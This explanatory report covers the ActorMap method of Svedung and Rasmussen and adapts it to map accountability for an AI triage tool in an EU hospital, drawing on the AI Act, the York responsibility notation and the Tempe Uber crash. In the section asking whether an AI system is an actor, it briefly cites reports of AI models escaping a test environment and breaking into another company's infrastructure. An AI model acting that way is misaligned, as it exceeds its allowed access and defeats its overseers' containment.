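# The ActorMap of Svedung and Rasmussen and its use in mapping AI accountability

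## What an ActorMap is and what it was made for

An ActorMap is a diagram of the organisations and people whose decisions affect the conditions for accidents in a particular line of work. It arranges them by system level, with government at the top and the people who do the work at the bottom. Inge Svedung and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 2000, along with the AcciMap, a diagram for analysing single accidents. Svedung was at the University of Karlstad in Sweden, and Rasmussen was an engineer who had worked for decades on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

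Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, illustrate the format with the road transport of dangerous goods in Sweden. The top row of their map holds seven ministries: Industry and Trade, Labour, the Environment, Defence, Justice, Transport and Communications, and the Interior. The level below holds national agencies, including the road administration, the police board and the chemicals inspectorate, along with business federations, employers' organisations and trade unions. The next level down has regional and local authorities, which plan roads and inspect traffic and workplaces, and eight kinds of company. Four kinds produce the goods, forward them, run terminals for them or receive them. The other four make tanks and packaging, make vehicles, build roads or maintain roads.

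An ActorMap of a tanker crash shows the organisations that decided, often long before the crash, how strong the tank would be, what condition the road would be in and what rules the haulier would work under. It doesn't include the truck or the driver, although the driver is where most people look first after a crash.

### Safety as a control problem

The reasoning behind the map comes from an earlier paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), which starts from the point that injuries, pollution and lost investment all follow from losing control of some physical process. The operator is only the last of many people who control that process. Government passes laws, regulators and associations turn the laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace, a company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn the policy into plans, and the staff act on the process itself.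 Each level has to add detail that the level above could not have known. Information also travels upwards through logs, work reports, operations reviews, incident reports and accident analyses.

Rasmussen came to this from control engineering, and the two streams correspond to the two things a feedback controller needs: a target and a measurement of how far off target the system is. The 2000 book explains the idea with weapons. A gunner calculates a shell's path beforehand and cannot correct it after firing, whereas a target-seeking missile keeps measuring the target's position and corrects its course. Rasmussen and Svedung want risk management to work like the missile, so objectives have to reach the people who act, and information about actual conditions has to come back in terms that someone can compare with the objectives. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016),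 which applied the framework to outdoor recreation accidents in Australia, uses the term "vertical integration" for this two-way flow.

Outside pressures disturb every level. Governments face a shifting political climate, companies face markets and financial pressure, and the workforce's skills and education change, as does the technology. Technology changes faster than management, and legislation changes more slowly still. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to work out detailed prescriptions, and that a "general duty clause" in workplace law helped to fill the gap. The clause obliges employers to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards but lets them decide how. This kind of law leaves the detailed rule-making to the company, so a company on an ActorMap may write rules as well as follow them.

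The other half of the framework concerns how people work within these rules. No instruction settles every detail of a job, so workers and managers decide the rest by their own criteria. Rasmussen pictures this as movement in a space with three edges: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an error or an accident may follow. Management pushes practice away from economic failure, and people push it away from an unacceptable workload because they want to save effort, so it drifts towards the limit of acceptable performance. The drift is hard to notice in a system with several layers of defence, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

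The Clapham Junction rail accident in Britain is a clear example. After changes to the signal wiring, three people were supposed to check the work independently: the technician, the supervisor and the system engineer. With staff short and schedules tight, the supervisor began helping with the wiring. The supervisor's and the engineer's separate checks lapsed, and the technician did the one remaining check as part of the wiring job. Rasmussen and Svedung describe this division of work as more efficient, which it was on ordinary days.

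Often the people involved do not share a workplace. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge in 1987 to choices about the ship's design, harbours, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers made the ship less stable. A transfer to a different port changed the docking procedure, and time pressure shaped the crew's habits. Each decision-maker was trying to be cost-effective in one department, and none could see how all the choices combined.

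Rasmussen bases his claim that drift is a general law largely on court reports from Zeebrügge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, all disasters analysed with the outcome already known. His sample leaves out organisations that cut the same corners without a disaster. Later work does not fully correct this. *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, reviewed 26 AcciMap studies in fields from aviation to public health, but these also started from accidents. The ActorMap depends only on the weaker claim that people far from the scene decided much of what mattered there, which the cases support well.

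### From accident cases to a map of actors

Rasmussen and Svedung reach the ActorMap through a series of diagrams. They begin by choosing accidents that are representative of an industry and drawing a cause-consequence chart, an older engineering format, for the hazard involved. The chart centres on a critical event, when the hazard is released, with causes branching out before it and possible outcomes after it. In one example, the critical event is a drill catching a worker's clothing. Whether the worker is then bruised, injured or killed depends partly on whether a safety switch is within reach and whether a colleague is near enough to stop the drill.

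Such a chart covers the events and the acts closest to them, and the AcciMap adds the people further away. Its six levels are government; regulatory bodies and associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; physical processes and the activities of those on the scene; and equipment and surroundings. One AcciMap in the book covers a truck accident that spilled oil into a ditch and then into a stream connected to a town's drinking water. The lower levels show a slippery road, another truck blocking the way, a boulder at the roadside and a ruptured tank. The higher levels show transport scheduling, road maintenance planning, tank design regulations and, at the top, national transport policy. Rasmussen and Svedung include a decision if a different one could have changed the course of events, whether or not anyone broke a rule, because they intend the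 AcciMap for improving systems rather than allocating responsibility.

Svedung and Rasmussen think recommendations drawn from one accident would very likely be ad hoc, so they combine several AcciMaps of the same kind of accident into a generic AcciMap, built around the normal flow of the work. General headings such as "traffic obstacle" and "weather" replace the boulder and the snowfall. The generic map also has boxes that the oil-spill map lacks, such as inspections by police and customs, and the sender's choice of haulier. It describes an activity and marks where it can go wrong, rather than describing a single accident.

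The next step is the ActorMap, which Rasmussen and Svedung call an extract of the generic AcciMap showing the decision-makers. Making one is less mechanical than that suggests, because most boxes on a generic AcciMap hold decisions, plans and conditions rather than actors. To replace "Design regulations" with an actor, for example, the analyst has to find out who writes the regulations and which ministry is above them. This takes knowledge of the country's institutions that no accident diagram contains.

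The extraction also leaves out events, causes and equipment, along with any sign of how a given body contributed to an accident or how much. A ministry that once approved a budget and a manufacturer whose tank split open each appear as a box. But the reader can see a whole industry on one page, including bodies that would never consider themselves connected. The last diagram in the series, the InfoMap, adds the communication between the actors to the ActorMap.

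Two years after the book, Svedung and Rasmussen published a journal version of the method, *Graphic representation of accident scenarios* (2002), in *Safety Science*. They present the diagrams as aids to analysis and to discussion during fieldwork and audits, and say they are not offering a fully developed and tested tool. They could already point to one outside user, Andrew Hopkins, who had adopted the idea of AcciMapping in a book on the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford. Waterson and colleagues describe the ActorMap, the InfoMap and a "conflict map" of tensions between actors as components of the AcciMap. The 2000 book, however, treats the ActorMap as a separate diagram with its own purpose, and this report uses the term in that sense.

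### A whole sector and a single warehouse

An ActorMap helps analysts prepare fieldwork by showing which bodies shape an activity, so that they can then study how those bodies work on a normal day. The map of the dangerous-goods sector is too coarse for planning interviews, since it shows a company that makes, stores and delivers dangerous goods as a single box. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore drew a second ActorMap, of the distribution warehouse of one such company.

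The warehouse map starts at the group's executive board and descends through the company manager, the local manager and the head of logistics to the foreman and the shop floor. It gives numbers for many of the jobs, including two planners for domestic deliveries, four for exports, three people who load trucks and two who keep the stock list. The goods handlers rotate between two jobs, with 19 places for collecting items onto pallets and three for moving whole pallets. One coordinator looks after quality, environment and safety, and is also the safety adviser on dangerous goods. The analyst chooses how much detail to give each part of the map, and here sales, purchasing and the other cooperating departments get a single box each because the study was about goods handling.

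A small experiment from the same field study shows what this level of detail makes possible. Ten goods handlers received identical order lists of about 30 products and marked the sequence in which they would collect them. No two gave the same answer. Some picked so as to build a stable pile with the fragile goods on top, while others picked so as to drive less and rearranged the pile afterwards. These differences illustrate the freedom that every job contains, according to Rasmussen's theory, and how the wish to save effort influences the way workers use it. Their choices matter because a badly built pallet may be carrying hazardous material. Neither the sector map nor the order lists would have shown these differences.

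Rasmussen argued for studying risk vertically, across all levels at once, so it is a little odd that neither of these maps covers every level. The sector map goes down only as far as company management, where the warehouse map begins. An analyst who wants to follow a regulation from the ministry to the warehouse floor has to join the two.

### Eight questions about a control system

A map of actors is the start of an inquiry, and the 2000 book sets out the rest of it as eight questions about any system for controlling a hazard. In paraphrase:

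1. Who takes part in controlling the hazardous work, at each relevant system level?
2. Which part of the work does each of them control? (This is the actor's control space.)
3. Through which channels do they communicate?
4. Objectives: do the aims of the work, for safety as well as production, reach the people who must act on them?
5. Status information: do decision-makers know the actual state of affairs in terms they can compare with the objectives, and can they see where the limits of acceptable performance lie?
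6. Capability: do they understand the organisation, the technology and its safety design, and do they know which adjustments make a difference?
7. Awareness: does everyday work prompt them to think about risk?
8. Priorities: are they committed to safety, for example by paying to maintain the defences, and do regulators have any real influence on what managers put first?

Rasmussen's 1997 paper covered most of this under fewer headings. The book treats control space and the communication network as separate questions, which are easy to skip if one assumes that the official organisation chart is accurate. Rasmussen and Svedung write that a formal chart may show only how financial and legal responsibilities are distributed, while the actual division of work changes with the demands of the situation.

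An ActorMap is used to answer only the first of the eight questions. That answer still constrains the other seven, because if the analyst leaves a body off the map, no one will interview it or ask what it controls or knows.

### Accountability

None of the eight questions is directly about who has to answer to whom. Anyone who wants to use an ActorMap to study accountability therefore needs a definition from outside safety engineering. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a usable one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where people used "accountability" for almost anything good in government. He narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body with standing to judge the actor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and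 pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The word "may" in that last clause means that Bovens requires consequences to be possible, not that they must occur. Without that possibility, an actor is merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen cannot impose a penalty, yet they often get wrongs put right. Publishing information is not enough for Bovens either, because a published document may never reach anyone in particular who is entitled to question it.

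Being accountable in this sense is different from causing harm. A company that helps cause an accident is accountable to nobody for it if no forum can call the company to explain itself. A minister can be accountable to parliament for a budget even if it has harmed no one.

The AcciMap and the ActorMap came out of work on the causal side of that distinction, and the choice of actors reflects this. Bovens's examples of forums include parliaments, courts, audit offices and journalists. The dangerous-goods map has seven ministries and eight kinds of company, but none of those four forums. Svedung and Rasmussen had little reason to include them, since a court that sits after the crash does not decide how strong the tank will be. Some bodies on the map, such as the traffic inspectorate, could well serve as forums for the hauliers below them, but the map does not show whether the inspectors can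 demand an explanation or what happens if they are dissatisfied with the answer.

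## Drawing an ActorMap for an AI system

Nobody appears to have published an ActorMap of who is accountable for an AI system, so anyone drawing one has to borrow the procedure from other fields. The six steps are defining the purpose and the critical event, setting the boundary, adapting the system levels, listing the actors, placing them on the map, and having outsiders check it.

In this invented example, emergency doctors at a hospital in an EU country use a tool that reads a patient's notes, suggests how urgent the case is and proposes treatment. A small software company makes the tool. A larger company abroad developed the model it runs on, which is general-purpose, meaning it can handle many kinds of task.

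### Purpose and critical event

The hospital's map includes the bodies whose decisions shape the work, which are all that an analyst trying to prevent harm would need to map. It also includes the forums that can question those bodies, because its purpose is accountability.

The critical event here is a doctor acting on a wrong suggestion from the tool. If the analyst chose a leak of patient notes instead, the data protection authority would become central and the medical association would hardly matter, so it is better to map the two events separately. With a vague event such as "the tool causes harm", almost any organization would qualify for the map and nobody could finish it.

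### How far upstream to go

For AI products, a great many organisations meet Rasmussen and Svedung's test of whether a different decision could have changed events. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched for public documents about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract the relationships between the organisations mentioned. From more than 13,000 documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, they built a network of about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without the rarely mentioned ones. Among companies in the network, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the ties, and Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most.

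These figures count reported relationships, not how much one firm relies on another, and coverage is densest around the 36 starting companies. The relationships in the dataset seem mostly accurate. The researchers checked 50 by hand, could not verify four, and found one error in the rest. But the dataset leaves out private deals, and the contract between the hospital's tool maker and the model developer may never be reported in the press. The hospital can use the dataset to find possible names and will still have to ask its supplier to confirm them.

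The map can stop at the last supplier whose decisions could have made the suggestion right or wrong. The model developer belongs on the map because it chose the training data and decided how much to test medical answers. A cloud company that hosts the model also belongs if it decides when to retire an old version, since the new one may answer differently. The chip maker does not, because a different chip would almost certainly have produced the same suggestion.

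*Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025), the closest published work to an AI ActorMap, also used a study of actors to set its boundary. It examines two Dutch agencies that use algorithms to award social security benefits and enforce the rules. The agencies exchange data automatically with other bodies, so a safety analysis of one agency alone could miss causes elsewhere. The researchers therefore began with an actor analysis. They charted the formal relations between the bodies from documents and interviews, then studied what each one wanted, how it saw the problem and what resources it had. They used the results to decide what to include in a system safety analysis, which models who controls a process and looks for ways that control can fail.

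Their chart links bodies by formal relations instead of stacking them by level. The Netherlands had recently appointed a supervisor to coordinate the oversight of algorithms, but at the time of the study the supervisor had no formal power of its own and had to rely on other regulators. The chart shows this dependence, which an ActorMap would hide by showing the supervisor as just another regulator.

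### Levels

The AcciMap's six levels suit an industry that answers to one national government. Keeping them makes it easier to compare maps from different fields, but some systems need more. In *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, Hamim, Hasanat-E-Rabbi and colleagues (2022) used eight levels to map a fatal collision between a train and a van at a level crossing in Bangladesh. They added a level for national committees above the usual six, and one for international committees above that.

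At that top level they recorded that the Asian Railway Association had not followed up its work on road and rail connections, and they recommended a unit to monitor such work. The link from this to the broken light and the crash looks weak. If a map has an extra level, analysts will tend to find something to put in it.

The case for including an EU level on the hospital's map is stronger, because EU law defines the roles of the hospital and the tool maker. The map therefore starts with EU bodies and goes down through national government, regulators, regional and funding bodies, and companies to clinical work.

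### Three ways to find the actors

Rasmussen and Svedung derived their actors from a set of accidents. This grounds the map in evidence, since every actor on it made a decision that contributed to an accident. But the method needs several well-investigated accidents of the same kind, and it can miss an organization whose failure has not yet hurt anyone.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) describes the current guide to AcciMaps, which has ten steps and reverses the order. The analyst sets the aim, collects data, adjusts the levels and then, as step four, draws an ActorMap of everyone with safety responsibilities. After that, the analyst maps the events and looks for contributing factors, using the ActorMap to decide which level each factor belongs on. One accident is enough for this, and the map is a useful list of places to look, but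 the analyst may find causes only among the actors already on it.

Experts can also list the actors from their own knowledge. *A systems thinking approach to understanding youth active recreation* (Koorts, Salmon and colleagues, 2022) maps the bodies that influence how much young people in Victoria, Australia, exercise outside organised sport. Specialists in the subject and the method wrote down every actor they knew of, 66 in all, and sorted them into seven levels, from international organisations to the built and natural environment. The researchers then showed the map to 23 people from 16 organisations in 60- to 90-minute interviews and asked what was missing or wrong.

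The interviews added 59 actors, bringing the total to 125. Regulators, advocacy groups and industry associations made up the largest group, with 44. The specialists had decades of experience between them but had missed almost half of the final list. Listing actors is quick and does not require an accident to study, but it does not show which of the 125 matter.

The EU AI Act provides a first list of actors for an AI system's map. It defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private personal use. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these definitions to sort the parties in AI incidents and added their own term, "upstream provider", for whoever supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred.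 In the illustration, the tool maker is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the model developer is the upstream provider if the model was at fault.

Other roles include model adapters, who fine-tune a general model for a narrower job, and integrators, who build the model into an application, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The IT firm that connects the tool to the hospital's patient records is an integrator.

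It can be hard to identify who filled each role from public records. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, mostly from press reports, to compare them with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Of these, 3,828 involved misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, and 1,706 of the misuse records (45%) had no named provider or deployer. Their main sample of 1,901 incidents can't be used to estimate how often parties are identifiable, because it includes only incidents involving a known company with filings.

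Public records sometimes show who deployed an AI system but not who built it. In 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The records list Amazon as the deployer but don't list the machine's builder. An investigator inside the company could have read the builder's name on the nameplate, so an insider can find out more than the public record shows. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI tool knows who sold it the tool, though it may not know whose model is inside.

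The hospital's analyst has no series of accidents to work from, so would do best to start with the legal roles and fill in names with help from people who know the hospital and its regulators. The analyst can then check incident reports about similar tools for any organization that has no counterpart on the list.

### Placing the actors

The Australian study placed each actor at the level it mainly targets. The World Health Organization was therefore placed at the international level, although it also influences governments. Several interviewees wanted to move actors to levels that matched what the actors really did. Some not-for-profit groups lobby actors at higher levels while others run activities on the ground, and statutory bodies have a degree of independence that seemed to warrant a separate level.

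For a first draft, it is better to place actors by formal type, because someone else can easily check the placement. Placing them by real influence may be more accurate, but it takes fieldwork and is easier to dispute. The draft can include a note wherever people object to a placement. The hospital's map might then look like this.

| System level | Shape the work | Added because they can demand an explanation | Number |
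|---|---|---|---|
| EU bodies | European Commission; European standards bodies | European Parliament | 3 |
| National government | Health ministry; ministry for digital affairs | National parliament | 3 |
| Regulators, courts and associations | AI market surveillance authority; medical-device authority; data protection authority; health-care inspectorate; body that certifies the tool; medical association | Courts; patient ombudsman; news media | 9 |
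| Regional and funding bodies | Regional health authority; health insurers | None | 2 |
| Companies and hospital management | Model developer; tool maker; cloud company; maker of the patient-record system; IT firm that installs the tool; executive board; procurement office; hospital IT department; quality and safety office | Hospital supervisory board | 10 |
| Clinical work | Head of the emergency department; doctors; triage nurses; patients | None | 4 |
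| Total | 25 | 6 | 31 |

An actor can belong in more than one column. Parliaments pass laws as well as ask questions, and the inspectorate may well be a forum for the hospital. Patients are on the map because their choices also affect the work. Wong and Pawlicki give the example of a radiotherapy patient who refused the usual tattoo that guides the beam. Staff used a temporary marker instead, and a mix-up over reference points sent the beam 10 cm off target.

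The suppliers share a level with the hospital's management, much as tank makers and hauliers did on the dangerous-goods map. The hospital and its suppliers don't supervise each other. The hospital can set requirements in a contract, and the tool maker decides what the tool will do.

### Where a single hierarchy breaks down

The model developer is abroad, but the table puts it below the national health ministry, which may have no authority over it. International levels like those on the Bangladesh map do not solve this, because the developer answers to a different national government. The analyst can add a second column for the ministries and regulators of the developer's country. That could double the size of the map, so it makes sense to add only the foreign bodies that can make demands of the developer about this model, and otherwise to write the country in the developer's box.

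Firms also hold several roles at once. If the cloud company also developed the model, the hospital's map has 30 actors instead of 31. Giving that company one box would hide its double role, but a separate box for each role would make its two decisions look independent. The least bad solution is to draw a box for each role, put the firm's name in each and count the firm once. Roles can also change. Wang and colleagues explain that under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose. If the hospital started using the urgency score to decide whom to send home, it might need a second box as a provider.

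Some relationships form a circle. According to descriptions in the dataset of Cen and colleagues, Microsoft invested in the technology company G42, a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. No arrangement of levels can put each firm above the next, so an ActorMap can show the four firms, but a network diagram is needed to show the circle.

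Open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run, cause a different difficulty. If the hospital's tool maker had used one, the model's developer might have no contract with the tool maker and not know the hospital exists, and it could not recall the copy. The developer still made choices that affected the suggestion, so by Rasmussen and Svedung's test it belongs on the map, with a note that no contract connects it to anyone there. Its share in any error will be hard to establish. Wang and colleagues argue that once someone has fine-tuned a model or built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts.

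### Is the AI system an actor?

Some existing ActorMaps include things as well as people. The ActorMap in Wong and Pawlicki's radiotherapy example includes a datasheet and the positioning aid. The Australian map has 13 entries for the built and natural environment, and interviewees wanted policy documents on it because these influenced the system as an actor would.

AI systems have a stronger claim to a place on an ActorMap than a datasheet does, because some of them act without anyone approving each step. Cen and colleagues' dataset includes press reports from July 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A map of that incident without the models would omit the systems that carried out the break-in.

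One argument against including the tool in the ActorMap is that Rasmussen and Svedung meant the map to show decision-makers, and the AcciMap already has a level for equipment. A stronger argument is that accountability requires the possibility of consequences. The hospital's tool might generate a reason for its suggestion, but no court can fine it, and switching it off is a repair that the hospital pays for. Giving the tool a box would also let everyone around it shift blame onto it.

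An accountability map should show the AI system but not count it as an actor. The analyst can draw the system in a different shape below the clinical level and connect it to the actors who can change it, configure it or switch it off. If the system can act on its own, the map should also show what it may do without approval and who decided that.

### Having outsiders check the map

The 59 actors added in Australia are the best argument for this step, but the researchers had picked organisations to interview from their own draft map. An organisation that the specialists had overlooked and their contacts didn't know was unlikely to be invited. In Bangladesh, one author drafted the combined ActorMap and AcciMap, the others reviewed it, and the principal investigator of the original crash investigation validated it. This check was hardly independent, because two of the authors had been on that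 investigation team.

The hospital should include people who had no part in choosing the tool, such as a patients' group, a nurse from another hospital and someone from the inspectorate. It should also ask the suppliers. Wong and Pawlicki summarise an analysis of another radiotherapy incident, in which staff positioned a patient using the wrong reference image. The analysts listed the equipment manufacturers among four decision-makers and noted that their devices did not fully work together. They entered "Not described" for the manufacturers' understanding of the situation and for the context they worked in.

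Having reviewers correct a draft map does not show whether a second analyst would draw the same map from scratch, and neither the Australian nor the Bangladeshi study tested this. Allmendinger and colleagues provide partial evidence. They had two AI models independently name the provider and deployer in a sample of incidents, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Over three runs, agreement was lower for deployers, who used the system (0.66 to 0.84), than for providers, who made it (0.86 to 0.92).

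Both models came from the same company, followed the same written rules and only had to fill a few roles for each incident. Two people drawing a map of 31 actors on six levels would probably agree less. The hospital could easily check this by having two analysts list the actors separately, and then asking the outside reviewers about every name that appears on only one list.

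## Recording who is responsible for what

Rasmussen and Svedung aimed the AcciMap at the design of improved systems, "not at allocation of responsibility". The ActorMap comes from the same method, so an analyst who writes duties next to its boxes is doing something close to what they ruled out.

Their practical reason was that, after an accident, an investigator can easily find someone near the scene who broke a rule, often just by working the way everyone there worked. Work rarely goes exactly by the rules, which is why civil servants can disrupt an office by following every rule to the letter. The person who broke the rule is likely to be punished, while the people who set the schedule or the staffing level carry on as before. Accident reviews often conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70–80% of cases.

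Blame also makes people less willing to report problems. Safety engineers try to prevent this with a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents and concerns without fear. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), Porter, Ryan and colleagues mention that NHS England advises its incident investigators not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame and liability. They think this caution can go too far, since causing something is only one of the conditions for being liable or blameworthy.

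The reply to Rasmussen and Svedung is that an organisation can assign duties in advance without blaming anyone. Ryan, Porter and colleagues make this case for systems such as self-driving cars and medical software in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. They argue that unclear duties expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes. They reject the opposing view that it may be a good thing if nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, because individuals then escape unfair blame.

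A list of duties is meant to be forward-looking, but it can also be used to look back. Ryan and colleagues want the list to be part of a safety assurance case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and they expect courts to consult that document after an accident. Staff who know this may not want their names on the list. It helps to assign duties to positions rather than named people, and to record beside each duty what its owner could and couldn't do, so that the list can also protect the owner.

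An analyst can use an ActorMap to list duties, find gaps before anyone is hurt, and decide whom to question afterwards. But being on the map does not mean that an actor shares the blame, since a minister who did nothing wrong may belong there.

### What each actor controls

Before writing down a duty, the analyst has to know the owner's control space, which the organisation chart may not show. Rasmussen and Svedung list six criteria that influence how people divide the work in practice:

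- norms and practice, including union agreements about which profession does what
- load-sharing, both in the plan and informally during the day
- functional de-coupling, which means dividing the work so that people need to exchange less information
- competency
- access to information
- safety and reliability, which can mean giving a critical function to more than one person so that each can check it independently.

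These criteria often conflict. At Clapham Junction, load-sharing took priority over safety under time pressure, and the independent checks of the wiring stopped. Someone who read only the list of duties would have seen three checks, each with a different owner, and probably been reassured.

Gene Rochlin and colleagues studied an opposite example, the aircraft carrier, in the 1980s. The crew switched between formal ranks, a looser arrangement across ranks when the tempo was high, and a third arrangement for emergencies. Each person belonged to several overlapping groups and watched what the others were doing. Rasmussen and Svedung expect most businesses would see this overlap as inefficiency and gradually lose it.

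For the hospital with the triage tool, this means asking who actually carried out each duty last week, what else they were doing at the time, and whether they could have stopped the work. It also means asking about both a quiet morning and a crowded Saturday night, since the answers may differ.

### The York notation

Ryan and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, record responsibilities with one basic formula: "Actor (A) is (type) responsible for Occurrence (O)". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks one that comes from an AI system. The type is one of four senses of "responsible", which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

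- Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position.
- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. Porter and colleagues suggest a test for this: the actor's contribution must be a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome.
- Legal responsibility means liability to punishment or to paying compensation. For negligence, the actor must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and the breach must have caused a harm within the scope of that duty.
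- Moral responsibility, for Ryan and colleagues, means that it is reasonable to ask the actor for a justification. A good justification may clear the actor of blame.

An AI system can have tasks and be a cause of an outcome, but it cannot be liable or answerable. If the hospital's tool underrates an urgent case, investigators must also examine the people and companies responsible for the tool.

The analyst draws two diagrams. The first shows the actors, their duties and the resources they rely on, such as a training database. The second adds what went wrong or might go wrong, using guidewords from older safety methods, so that "Warning of collision*" becomes "(Late) Warning of collision*". The analyst then works out how each role responsibility changes as a result. For example, a company that did its risk assessment badly becomes answerable for it.

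Many organisations already record duties in a RACI table, which lists who is responsible for each task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Ryan and colleagues accept RACI tables for assigning large tasks, such as preparing a safety case, but think they're inadequate for the long supply chain behind a machine-learning system, for systems with no end user, and for questions of legal liability. Their argument is only a few lines long, and they didn't try the two methods on the same project. A hospital that already has a RACI table could reasonably keep it and add the missing information.

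The York notation can show that the tool maker is answerable for its testing, but it has no place to record who may demand the answer, which an accountability map also needs. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly include responsibility to others. The forums on the hospital's ActorMap, such as the courts and the patient ombudsman, can fill that gap.

### The Tempe crash

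Ryan and colleagues tried their notation on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving system was in control and a safety driver was at the wheel. The main actors, duties and shortfalls in Ryan and colleagues' analysis are as follows.

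| Actor | Duty before the crash | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | Oversee the testing of automated vehicles | Inadequate control over testing |
| Uber ATG | Assess risks, build the driving system, train and monitor safety drivers, maintain a safety culture | Insufficient risk assessment; no monitoring of the driver's attention |
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | Late warning |
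| Safety driver | Watch for hazards and take over in an emergency | Insufficient monitoring; late intervention |
| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | Crossed where there was no crosswalk |

The NTSB's findings confirm that the warning came late. Bus & Motorcoach News reported that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, it kept changing its classification and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Ryan and colleagues explain that each change erased the record of her movement.

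The driving system was therefore a cause of the crash, and Uber ATG was answerable for the system's risk assessment. A better system seems to have been possible. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, though this was the company's own estimate.

The safety driver was answerable too. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, so only she carried criminal liability. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Porter and colleagues agree that the driver was negligent, but also cite her as an example of a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the legal consequences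 of failures that others share.

They propose four tests of whether a duty is fair to its owner. It should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the owner's other duties. Watching the road was a clear duty, and on that evening she could have done it. But Uber was relying on one person to stay alert in a car that usually drove itself, and nobody was checking that she did. Fortune reported that less than five months earlier the company had cut its test crews from two people to one, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A second person's check had also been lost at Clapham Junction, though not by company decision.

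Regulation was also weak, since NHTSA's rules made Uber's safety assessment voluntary. The NTSB later recommended making such assessments compulsory for companies that test these vehicles, and NHTSA (2020) quoted the recommendation in its reply. NHTSA, a federal agency, is the only regulator that Ryan and colleagues discuss, although Arizona's government decided whether Uber could test on the state's roads. An ActorMap would have made this omission easier to notice because it shows levels of government separately.

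The York analysis treats Uber ATG as a single actor, so it can't show who in the company decided to remove the second driver or who did the risk assessment. Ryan and colleagues admit this and call it a problem of "many hands". They also already knew the outcome when they drew the diagrams. Experts have given them positive feedback, but they haven't yet run a formal study with safety practitioners or tried the method on a real safety case. They still need criteria for when an actor is answerable rather than merely a cause.

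### Duties under EU law

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act divides legal duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also identify and reduce that risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and have it assessed against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The deployer of such a system must follow the instructions, monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones.

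In July 2026 the EU postponed those high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The hospital's tool could fall under either date, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use and software that proposes treatment is probably a medical device.

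In December 2026, the model developer already has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, but the Act's high-risk duties don't yet bind the tool maker or the hospital. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. The Act's bans also apply. The newest covers systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and its grace period ended on 2 December, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

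The analyst should write a start date next to each legal duty and check who enforces it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, so someone using an older map may send complaints to the wrong body. The hospital also has duties under medical and data protection law, which the postponement didn't change.

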